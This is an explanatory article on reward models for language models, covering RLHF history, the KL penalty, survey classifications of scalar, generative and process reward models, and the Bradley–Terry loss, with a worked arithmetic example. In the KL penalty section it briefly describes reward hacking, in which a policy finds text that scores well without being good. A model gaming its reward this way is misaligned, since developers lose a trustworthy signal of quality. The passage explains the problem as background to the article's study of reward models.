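# Reward models for language models: scalar, generative and process designs and their uses

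## What a reward model is

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgement of the response's quality that a computer can use as a number. Developers use this number in place of a verdict from a person or an answer key. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes uses at three stages: selecting a language model's training examples, supplying the signal during training, and ranking candidate answers once the model is in service.

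The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a quantity called reward. Researchers in that field use the term more loosely than those who work on language models. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any function that assigns rewards, including a formula that a researcher writes by hand. In work on language models, it normally means a trained neural network.

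### Prompts, responses and policies

The prompt is the text the user supplies, such as a question, an instruction or a document to summarise. The response is the text the language model produces in return, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

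In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability distribution from which that token is drawn. In practice, "the policy" means the language model that is being trained or whose responses are being scored or selected. The reward usually comes once, after the last token, because it applies to the response as a whole.

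Training then runs in a loop. The software draws a prompt, the policy generates a response, and a scorer returns a number. The learning algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse. Xiao and Zhu point out that the reward does not have to be differentiable, so nobody needs to work out how a small change in the model's parameters would change the score. The algorithm uses only the score, so the scorer can be a person, a short program or another neural network.

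### Three solutions to one problem

A small arithmetic problem is enough to show how these scorers differ.

> Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each, and pays with $50. What is her change?

The problem resembles those in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) for research on mathematical reasoning. Suppose a language model produces three solutions to the problem.

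| Solution | Pens | Notebooks | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 50 − 22 = 28 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 50 − 22 = 38 |
| C | 4 × 3 = 14 | 2 × 5 = 8 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 50 − 22 = 28 |

Every step of A is right. B is right until the last line, which has a subtraction error. C gets two products wrong, one too high by two and the other too low by two, but the errors happen to cancel, so its final answer is right.

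Any sensible scorer ranks A first. The order of B and C depends on what the score is for. Ana wants the correct change, which C gives her, while B is ten dollars out. A teacher might well prefer B, because B contains one slip and C contains two. The teacher's concern matters a good deal when training a language model, because a full reward for C makes "4 × 3 = 14" more likely next time, when there may be no second error to cancel it. A good scorer for training should therefore give A a high mark, B a low mark for its answer, and C a clearly lower mark than A, even though both end in 28. If it scores individual steps, it should mark only the last step of B as wrong.

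### Rewards that a program can compute

A few lines of code can check the answer to Ana's problem by extracting the final number and comparing it with 28, so this check doesn't need a learned scorer. A reward is verifiable when a rule or program computes it, for example by comparing an answer with a key or running a unit test on a piece of code. The simplest verifiable reward is the goal reward that Yu and colleagues describe, which is 1 if the agent has reached the specified goal and 0 otherwise.

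A verifiable reward takes almost no compute per response, and it has no parameters fitted to human opinion that could be wrong on unfamiliar text. But it scores only what the rule checks. The check for 28 gives A and C a 1 and B a 0, so the sound solution and the lucky one get the same score, and B gets no credit for its three correct steps.

The other limitation of an answer key is that it only covers problems whose answers are already known. Training exercises come with answers, but a new problem typed in by a user usually doesn't. Cobbe and colleagues trained a scorer for this situation. They used an answer key to label the training data, and the resulting network then ranked solutions to problems whose answers it did not have. A learned scorer can thus be useful even in mathematics, where answer keys are plentiful.

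Most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors categorise prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering only about 18%. The mix has no doubt changed since 2022, but a request for a short story or a politer email still has no correct answer to check the result against.

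Researchers have tried to fill the gap with formulas. For summaries they usually used ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE agreed with the human choice about 57% of the time on output from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on output from the paper's better models. The paper's learned reward models still agreed with the human choice 62% of the time on those harder pairs.

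### Why people cannot do all the scoring

Having people score responses directly would avoid the errors a reward model makes in imitating human judgement, but it would take too much human scoring, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy produces in training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. With a learned reward, their systems needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

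Even the reduced amount of human labelling is considerable for language. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labour and much of the researchers' own time. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by having about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, since a ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. They gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used a separate set of 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. Reward models are economical because people judge only a limited sample and the network extends their judgements to everything else.

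A model can also learn without scores, by copying good responses that people write. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it normally comes first. But it requires people who can produce the desired output, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can only recognise it. Stiennon and colleagues add that training by imitation does not penalise an invented fact more than an odd choice of synonym. A score for the whole response can take into account how serious each mistake is.

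How well a reward model can stand in for human judgement depends on the people who supply the preferences. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training, so the models had not merely memorised the preferences of particular labelers. But labelers disagreed more than a quarter of the time, which left no agreed judgement to learn in those cases. More recent work often takes the preferences from another language model, as Zhong and colleagues describe. This lowers the cost, but the question of whose judgement counts then applies to that model.

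### The training objective

Once there is a scorer, it may seem that training should simply push the score as high as possible. The usual objective subtracts something first:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt and y is a response that the policy π generates for it. The scorer gives the response a reward r(x, y), and E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, the average over prompts and responses. This term pushes the policy toward responses that score higher.

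π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of a language model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is calculated by taking the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy, subtracting the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the result over many responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, and the whole subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

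Ana's problem gives a numerical example of the trade-off. Suppose, unrealistically, that A, B and C are the only possible responses, that the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the scorer gives 1 to A and 0 to the others. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
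|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shifted towards A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

With a small β, the policy that always produces A ranks best. With β = 1, it ranks worse than no training, even though A is the best solution. This result would be perverse if the scorer were perfect and nobody cared about variety.

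The penalty can limit the effect of a scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives 1 to C and 0 to A and B. A policy that always produces C has an expected reward of 1, but C had a probability of only 0.2 under the reference policy, so the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61. The divergence would be larger if C had been less probable. At β = 1 the objective is −0.61, below the 0.20 that the unchanged policy gets from the same scorer. At β = 0.1 the objective is 0.84, so optimization favors C despite the mistake. A lower β therefore places more trust in the scorer.

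Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most meaningful. Far from that region, a policy can find text that scores well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) adds a third reason, which is to preserve the model's command of language. Ouyang and colleagues found that, even with the penalty, performance on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell during reinforcement learning. They greatly reduced this decline by adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

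### Where the method came from

Researchers were learning rewards from human comparisons before they applied the method to language models. Christiano and colleagues credit work from 2012 with doing this for small control problems, mostly using hand-coded features. Their own contribution, in 2017, was to scale the method up. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference in reward between the two (the Bradley–Terry model). Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current reward predictions, and people judged clips of its newest behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is far from clear how to write a reward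 formula.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the improvement, but correcting for length reduced the preference for them by only about five percentage points.

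In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended reward modelling from single tasks to instructions in general with InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings, and then optimised the policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. In the best-known result, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though some of the improvement came from the demonstrations rather than the reward model. In a fairer test of the reward model, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved compute and larger reward models could be unstable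 in training.

Reward models also developed separately in work on mathematics, without human preferences or reinforcement learning. For each training problem, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions from a fine-tuned model and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second network, which they called a verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions to a new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

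As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged, their training set labeled a solution correct if it reached the right number, even when its reasoning was faulty, as in solution C. Four years later, Zhong and colleagues still list such false positives among the disadvantages of scoring by outcome.

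## How the surveys classify reward models

A survey by Zhong and colleagues in April 2025 set out a scheme that includes scoring by outcome as one class. Six more surveys had appeared by February 2026, and each of the seven divides the subject differently. Some of the differences are in vocabulary. Four of the surveys use "discriminative" for a scalar reward model, which returns a number without writing any text. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement, from which software reads a score or a choice. Other differences matter more because they affect which systems count as reward models and which systems a claim such as "generative models do better" covers.

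### What the surveys include

Zhong and colleagues cover how preferences are collected and how reward models are built and used. They sort models by type (discriminative, generative or implicit), a division they take from earlier work. An implicit reward comes from a policy's own probabilities, with no separate scorer. They also sort models by granularity, meaning how much of a response gets one score. An outcome reward model scores the complete response, and a process reward model scores each step. They focus on models with parameters fitted to data, so their scheme doesn't cover the check for "28" in Ana's problem.

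Zhong and colleagues also define outcome reward models more narrowly than others do, as models that predict the probability that a solution is correct, for problems that have a known answer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also let the score represent human preference or general quality. A scorer trained on people's choices between two emails is therefore an outcome reward model under Liu and colleagues' definition but not under Zhong and colleagues'.

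Three of the surveys have a broader scope. Yu and colleagues cover robots and games as well as language. They classify reward models by whether the reward comes from people or an AI model, whether the agent's motivation is extrinsic (tied to the task) or intrinsic (such as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states), and whether the reward model learns from demonstrations, goals or preferences. This scheme doesn't separate the designs that matter most for language models. For example, their table puts InstructGPT in the same row as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

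Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, defines reward models broadly enough to include hand-written rules, but by default he uses the term for learned scorers. He sorts methods by whether they use the reward during training, while the model generates its answer, or afterwards to correct the answer. The final version of the survey came out in November 2025 as *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*.

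Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, also include rules and use four contrasts: rule-based or data-driven, numerical or non-numerical, explicit or implicit, and general or fine-grained. Their preprint is an unreliable guide to individual papers, since its reference list includes an entry by "Doe, J." and gives one preprint number to three different works. The journal version, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment* (2026), replaces these contrasts with four questions: how researchers specify rewards mathematically, how they build them, how rewards interact with training methods, and how to assess them.

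The remaining surveys concentrate on reasoning. Liu and colleagues first posted theirs in October 2025 and had greatly enlarged it by August 2026. It covers images and video as well as text, but excludes general preference training with no reasoning focus and work that uses only rule-based rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers only step scorers and organises the field as a loop of producing data, building the model, using it and collecting better data. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models*, has the same loop.

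*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides rewards into model-based, rule-based and self-reward, in which the policy judges its own output. It gives much more space to reward hacking and scorer biases than the other surveys do. It appeared in February 2026, but its literature search ended in April 2025.

Papers that introduce new methods usually need only a short classification. *RRC* (2026), a paper on using generative reward models in reinforcement learning, divides mainstream designs into discriminative and generative. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction. This is enough for a paper about the form of a reward model's output, but it doesn't specify what the model scores or how it learned to score it.

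### Four separate questions

Although their terms differ, the surveys classify reward models by four properties: what the model outputs, how much text one score covers, whether the model scores each response alone (pointwise) or compares two (pairwise), and where its training labels came from.

| Survey | Form of output | Unit scored | Pointwise or pairwise | Source of labels or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
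| Zhong and colleagues | Discriminative, generative, implicit | Outcome, process | No separate axis | People, AI |
| Yu and colleagues | No axis | No axis | No axis | People, AI |
| Wu | Scalar, generative, semi-scalar | Outcome, process | Both | People, automated |
| Ji and colleagues | Numerical, non-numerical | General, fine-grained | No separate axis | People, AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Discriminative, generative | Outcome, process | Both | People, automated (for steps) |
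| Zheng and colleagues | Discriminative, generative, implicit | Process | No separate axis | People, automated, mixed |
| Pan and colleagues | Discriminative, generative | Outcome, process | No separate axis | People, automated |

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, solution B to Ana's problem goes wrong only in its last step, and four reward models could all detect that error but return quite different outputs. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

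| | One judgement of the solution | One judgement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.05 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.03 |
| Written judgement | "50 − 22 is 28, not 38. Incorrect." | "Pens correct. Notebooks correct. Total correct. Change incorrect: it should be 28." |

Both models in the right-hand column are process reward models, but one is scalar and the other generative. The usual trio of "scalar, generative and process" therefore mixes two axes, since the first two terms describe the form of a model's judgement and the third describes what it judges. The same mixture appears in a survey table where Pan and colleagues compare their work with others. They summarise Liu and colleagues' scheme as "ORM / PRM / generative", where ORM and PRM stand for outcome and process reward models. Liu and colleagues themselves keep the axes apart and discuss discriminative and generative process reward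 models separately.

Pairwise scoring is also easy to confuse with pairwise training. A pairwise scorer needs both responses as input for every judgement. Many scalar models learn from pairs in which one response is marked as better, but once trained they score each response separately. Zheng and colleagues describe the same arrangement for steps, where the model scores each partial solution separately and training applies the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between two scores.

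### Eight models on the four axes

The placements below mostly follow Liu and colleagues. The PairRM entry follows Zhong and colleagues' description of a classifier that compares candidates in pairs, and the Math-Shepherd labels follow Pan and colleagues.

| Model | Form of output | Unit scored | Scoring | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Number | Complete response | Pointwise | Preference pairs, curated by people and language models |
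| PairRM | Number | Complete response | Pairwise | Preferences between responses |
| GenRM | Written check, then the probability of "Yes" | Complete response | Pointwise | Correctness of answers, with model-written explanations |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Written principles and critique, then a score | Complete response | Pointwise | Preference datasets and mathematics problems |
| Math-Shepherd | Number | Step | Pointwise | Sampled completions, checked against known answers |
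| ThinkPRM | Written check with verdicts | Step | Pointwise | Human step labels and model-written checks |
| A policy trained by DPO | Number from a ratio of probabilities | Complete response, divisible into tokens | Pointwise | Preference pairs |
| ImplicitPRM | Number from a ratio of probabilities | Step | Pointwise | Labels for complete responses |

Zheng and colleagues list GenRM as a generative process reward model, presumably because its written check goes through the solution step by step. Liu and colleagues have better grounds for listing it as an outcome model, because it gives one probability for the whole solution. Zheng and colleagues also write that Math-Shepherd validates steps with symbolic tools and consistency checks. The symbolic-tools description looks like a mistake, since Pan and colleagues describe Monte Carlo labelling, in which a language model completes the solution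 many times from a given step and a program counts the correct final answers.

Much of the cost of training data for process reward models comes from the source of the labels, as the last column helps to show. Zhong and colleagues make a common generalisation when they name this high cost as a disadvantage of process reward models. The description is fair for models that need people to mark every step. Math-Shepherd replaces the human markers with computation, though this Monte Carlo labelling takes considerable computation, and ImplicitPRM needs no step labels at all.

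### Borderline cases

Suppose a model writes "the last subtraction is wrong" about solution B, and a separate output layer then produces a score of 0.05. Wu calls this design semi-scalar and puts it in a separate class. Liu and colleagues call it intermediate but keep it among the generative models, while Zheng and colleagues define a generative process reward model by this two-stage procedure. A workable test is whether the score depends on text the model writes while scoring. If it does, the model has the drawbacks of a generative design, since it must produce the critique one token at a time and a mistake in the critique can carry over into the score.

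By this test, a reward model trained on written critiques is still scalar, not generative, if it writes no critique when it scores a new solution. Pan and colleagues describe such a model, which first learns to reproduce GPT-4's written feedback and then trains on binary correctness labels to return a scalar.

The surveys disagree on how to classify a step scorer that predicts a label token. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, to predict each step's correctness as a token. Pan and colleagues class it as generative because it uses the language model's ability to predict the next token, while Liu and colleagues class it as discriminative.

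The arithmetic favours Liu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues give the usual way to read a score from two label tokens:

r = exp(q_yes) / ( exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no) )

Here q_yes and q_no are the raw scores that the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" before converting them into probabilities. If they are 2 and −1, r is about 0.95. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(q_yes) shows that r is the logistic function of q_yes − q_no. In an ordinary language model, each raw score is a weighted sum of the same internal values, so their difference is also a weighted sum of those values, which is what a scalar model's output layer computes. The model doesn't have to generate any text, and scoring takes about as much compute as it does with a scalar model.

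Pan and colleagues' grouping still reflects a real difference in training. A label-token model keeps its language model output layer, while a conventional scalar model replaces it with a new one. Pan and colleagues argue that this change of task can distort what the network learned earlier and make it perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. A label-token model therefore outputs a scalar but may share some of a generative model's training advantages.

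Value functions look like process reward models but measure something different. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates a given policy's expected future reward from its current state. For Ana's problem, that is the probability that the policy will reach 28 from a partial solution. A correctness model instead evaluates whether the step just written is right.

Solution C shows how much a correctness model and a value function can disagree. Suppose 5% of completions reach the correct answer, 28, after the first step, "4 × 3 = 14", and 95% do after the next step, "2 × 5 = 8", cancels that error. A correctness model should reject both steps, but a value function should give the second a high score.

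A value function that scores every step fits the definition of a process reward model, and the surveys treat Math-Shepherd as one although its labels estimate value. Its classification also needs an entry for what the score means. Liu and colleagues distinguish value labels from correctness labels, and Pan and colleagues classify the meaning of the reward on a separate axis, which they call semantics. Pan and colleagues also report that DuaShepherd, which predicts correctness and value separately, did better than a model using value alone. The distinction also matters when the policy changes, because a better policy may recover from a bad step more often, which raises the step's value without making it correct.

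A unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the result, fits most of the axes because it returns a number for a complete response and scores each response alone. But it has no learned parameters, so its classification varies between surveys. Wu's broad definition includes it as a "model-free" reward, and Ji and colleagues would call it a rule-based reward model. Pan and colleagues put rules in a category beside learned models, while Zhong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues leave out rule-only rewards. If a reward model is a learned function, a unit test is instead a verifiable reward. It can still supply labels for a reward model or serve as a tool for one. GenPRM, a generative process reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, runs code while it checks a solution.

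Rubrics combine a learned judgement with a fixed formula. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. If a language model writes the judgement on each criterion, the system as a whole belongs with generative reward models, even if a person chooses the weights and a program adds up the scores. If programs check every criterion, the rubric gives a verifiable reward.

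### Where implicit rewards belong

The schemes differ most in how they classify the reward inside a policy trained by DPO. That reward is β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), so a response gets a positive reward if it is more probable under the trained policy than under the reference policy. In the earlier example of the KL penalty, training moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If DPO had produced that change with β = 1, the implicit rewards would be about 0.47, −1.10 and −0.69.

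Zhong and colleagues treat implicit rewards as a third type, beside discriminative and generative ones. Liu and colleagues instead count them as discriminative, a category they divide into explicit and implicit models. Pan and colleagues discuss implicit rewards under reward shaping, a technique for adding intermediate rewards, because the probability ratio that defines them gives a value for every token.

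Other authors use "implicit" differently. Zheng and colleagues apply it to any process reward model that learns without step labels. This includes FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from the final outcome and trains a scorer on them, without using a ratio of probabilities. Ji and colleagues extend the term to examples placed in a prompt, arguing that they steer the model as a hidden reward would. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a reward is implicit when it is used only to select training examples and no reward value reaches the learning algorithm, even if an ordinary explicit scorer does the selecting.

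Liu and colleagues are right about the form of the output, because a ratio of probabilities is a number and computing it requires no written judgement. Zhong and colleagues' third type is based on a different criterion, whether anyone trained a separate scorer.

Whether a survey classes DPO policies as discriminative reward models affects how to read comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models typically outperform discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings. Zhong and colleagues report that implicit methods, such as DPO, generally do worse than explicit ones at reward modelling. Including DPO policies in the discriminative group may therefore lower its average for reasons unrelated to the lack of written reasoning. A fair test of whether written reasoning helps would compare generative models with explicit scalar ones.

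An explicit scalar reward model needs one network at scoring time, while an implicit reward needs two, because it is computed from the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Pan and colleagues warn that depending on the reference policy can assign credit to the wrong tokens. They add that when the policy being trained also supplies the reward, the reward depends on that policy's own probabilities, which may be poor.

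A DPO policy can be reused as a scorer, although Wu labels DPO "model-free" and says that model-free methods offer limited reuse. Pan and colleagues describe Reinforced Token Optimization, which trains a DPO model and then uses it as a fixed source of token rewards for a separate round of reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) computes an implicit reward from an openly available instruction-tuned model and its base model, and uses it to detect machine-written text without training a policy.

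## Scalar reward models, explicit and implicit

An ordinary, or explicit, scalar reward model and a policy trained by DPO can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. They differ in how they turn a response into a number. The explicit model has an output layer built for scoring, which a DPO policy lacks.

### From next-token prediction to a score

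Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide a language model into two parts. The backbone reads a sequence of tokens and produces a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The unembedding matrix turns this list into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. To build an explicit reward model, developers replace the matrix with a linear head, which is a single list of weights u, as long as the hidden representation h:

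r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of h and adding the results. Developers usually take h at the last token because it is the only position where the backbone has processed the whole prompt and response.

Suppose h has three entries instead of several thousand, and the head's weights are (0.5, 1, 1). If the backbone represents solution A to Ana's problem as (1, −0.5, 2), A's reward is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.0. If it represents solution B as (0.5, 0.25, 0), B's reward is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5.

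If h has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the linear head has only 4,096 weights, compared with about 410 million in the unembedding matrix. Nearly all of a reward model's ability to interpret text therefore comes from the backbone, which training normally updates along with the head.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Preference data contain no target scores, only a record of which response somebody chose. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to the option's utility, and the reward is the logarithm of that utility:

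P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) )

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) ) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The probabilities of separate choices multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. With a minus sign to turn the maximum into a minimum, each pair contributes

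loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

With rewards of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.818. The loss is 0.201 if the annotator chose A and 1.701 if the annotator chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.182.

| Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
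|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 | 0.818 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability of the recorded choice. Pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label therefore have the most influence on training. Some of those pairs are mislabeled, and the loss treats them the same way as the model's real errors.

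### Comparing scores across prompts

Suppose the model gave A and B rewards of 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss are the same. For any constant c,

σ( (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) ) = σ( r_A − r_B )

Since annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, c can differ between prompts. The data determine how far apart the scores of responses to a prompt should be, but not their overall level. The size of the differences matters because doubling both rewards would raise the predicted probability from 0.818 to 0.953.

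The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it leaves their absolute level undetermined. This is harmless when a program picks the best of several answers to one prompt, and in the KL-penalised training objective, where changing the level adds the same amount for every policy. It causes trouble when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above 1. An arithmetic solution with a reward of 1.2 is not necessarily better than an email with a reward of 0.8.

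In practice the levels are far from random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses from each of five language models to each of 4,000 prompts and averaged the rewards for each prompt. They then tried to predict the average from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a standard text embedding. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses, and 19% to 34% among mathematics prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes the network towards a single scale.

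But a reward level can be predictable without measuring quality. If a reward model gave every response to a coding prompt three extra points, a linear model could learn to predict that too. The paper's practical test sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward. This compares language models on the same prompt, so the extra points cancel.

Comparing responses to different prompts would put their rewards on a common scale. Sun and colleagues tried this with annotators simulated by an existing reward model with random errors added. The resulting reward models selected better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. The task would probably be harder for people than it was in the simulation, since they might have to decide whether a correct sum is better than a mediocre poem.

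### Ratings and several objectives

Ratings on a fixed scale supply the missing absolute level of the scores. Liu and colleagues give squared error as the typical loss for these data. If an annotator rates A's correctness as 4 and the model predicts 3.5, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25. Adding 10 to every prediction would now make the loss much larger.

Raters can also score several qualities separately. HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia, has ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A reward model can have one output for each attribute, each trained with squared error. Ranking responses or training a policy still requires combining the outputs into one number.

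The simplest way to combine attribute scores is with fixed weights, but different prompts call for different weights. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, uses what Zhong and colleagues describe as a gating layer, a small extra network that determines which objectives should count for the task. Suppose one response scores 4 for correctness and 2 for tone, and another scores 1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might suit a mathematics question, the totals are 3.6 and 1.6. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they are 2.4 and 3.4, so the second response ranks higher. The developer can at least see which attribute caused a low reward, which wouldn't be possible with a single score.

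It is difficult to get all annotators to mean the same thing by a rating of 3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of human and language-model annotators to build the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, and chose pairwise labels because they considered it impractical to enforce a shared standard for ratings. In their tests, the multi-objective model ArmoRM averaged 67.4 over seven benchmarks, against 69.1 for their own earlier 8-billion-parameter model. ArmoRM scored higher on hard pairs where style and substance conflict, with 55.8 against 49.3. The two models had different training data, so these results don't show whether multiple objectives help.

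### What Bradley–Terry assumes

Sun and colleagues state the assumptions about annotators that the Bradley–Terry formula requires: each response has one fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the same argument gives Thurstone's model, an older account of paired comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic reward model, under specific assumptions about the distributions.

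Putting all responses on one scale is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 81.8% of the time (a score difference of 1.5) and B to C 73.1% of the time (a difference of 1.0), the scores of A and C must differ by 2.5, which implies that people prefer A to C 92.4% of the time. A single scale also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A group's majority preferences can easily form a cycle, even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank a brief, a warm and a detailed draft of an email from best to worst. One ranks them brief, warm, detailed. Another ranks them warm, detailed, brief, and the last ranks them detailed, brief, warm. Two of the three people prefer brief to warm, two prefer warm to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same reward, just as it would if everyone were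 indifferent between them.

Unanimous choices cause a different problem. When everyone chooses the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the loss doesn't limit the gap and the model can overfit. Sun and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work on DPO.

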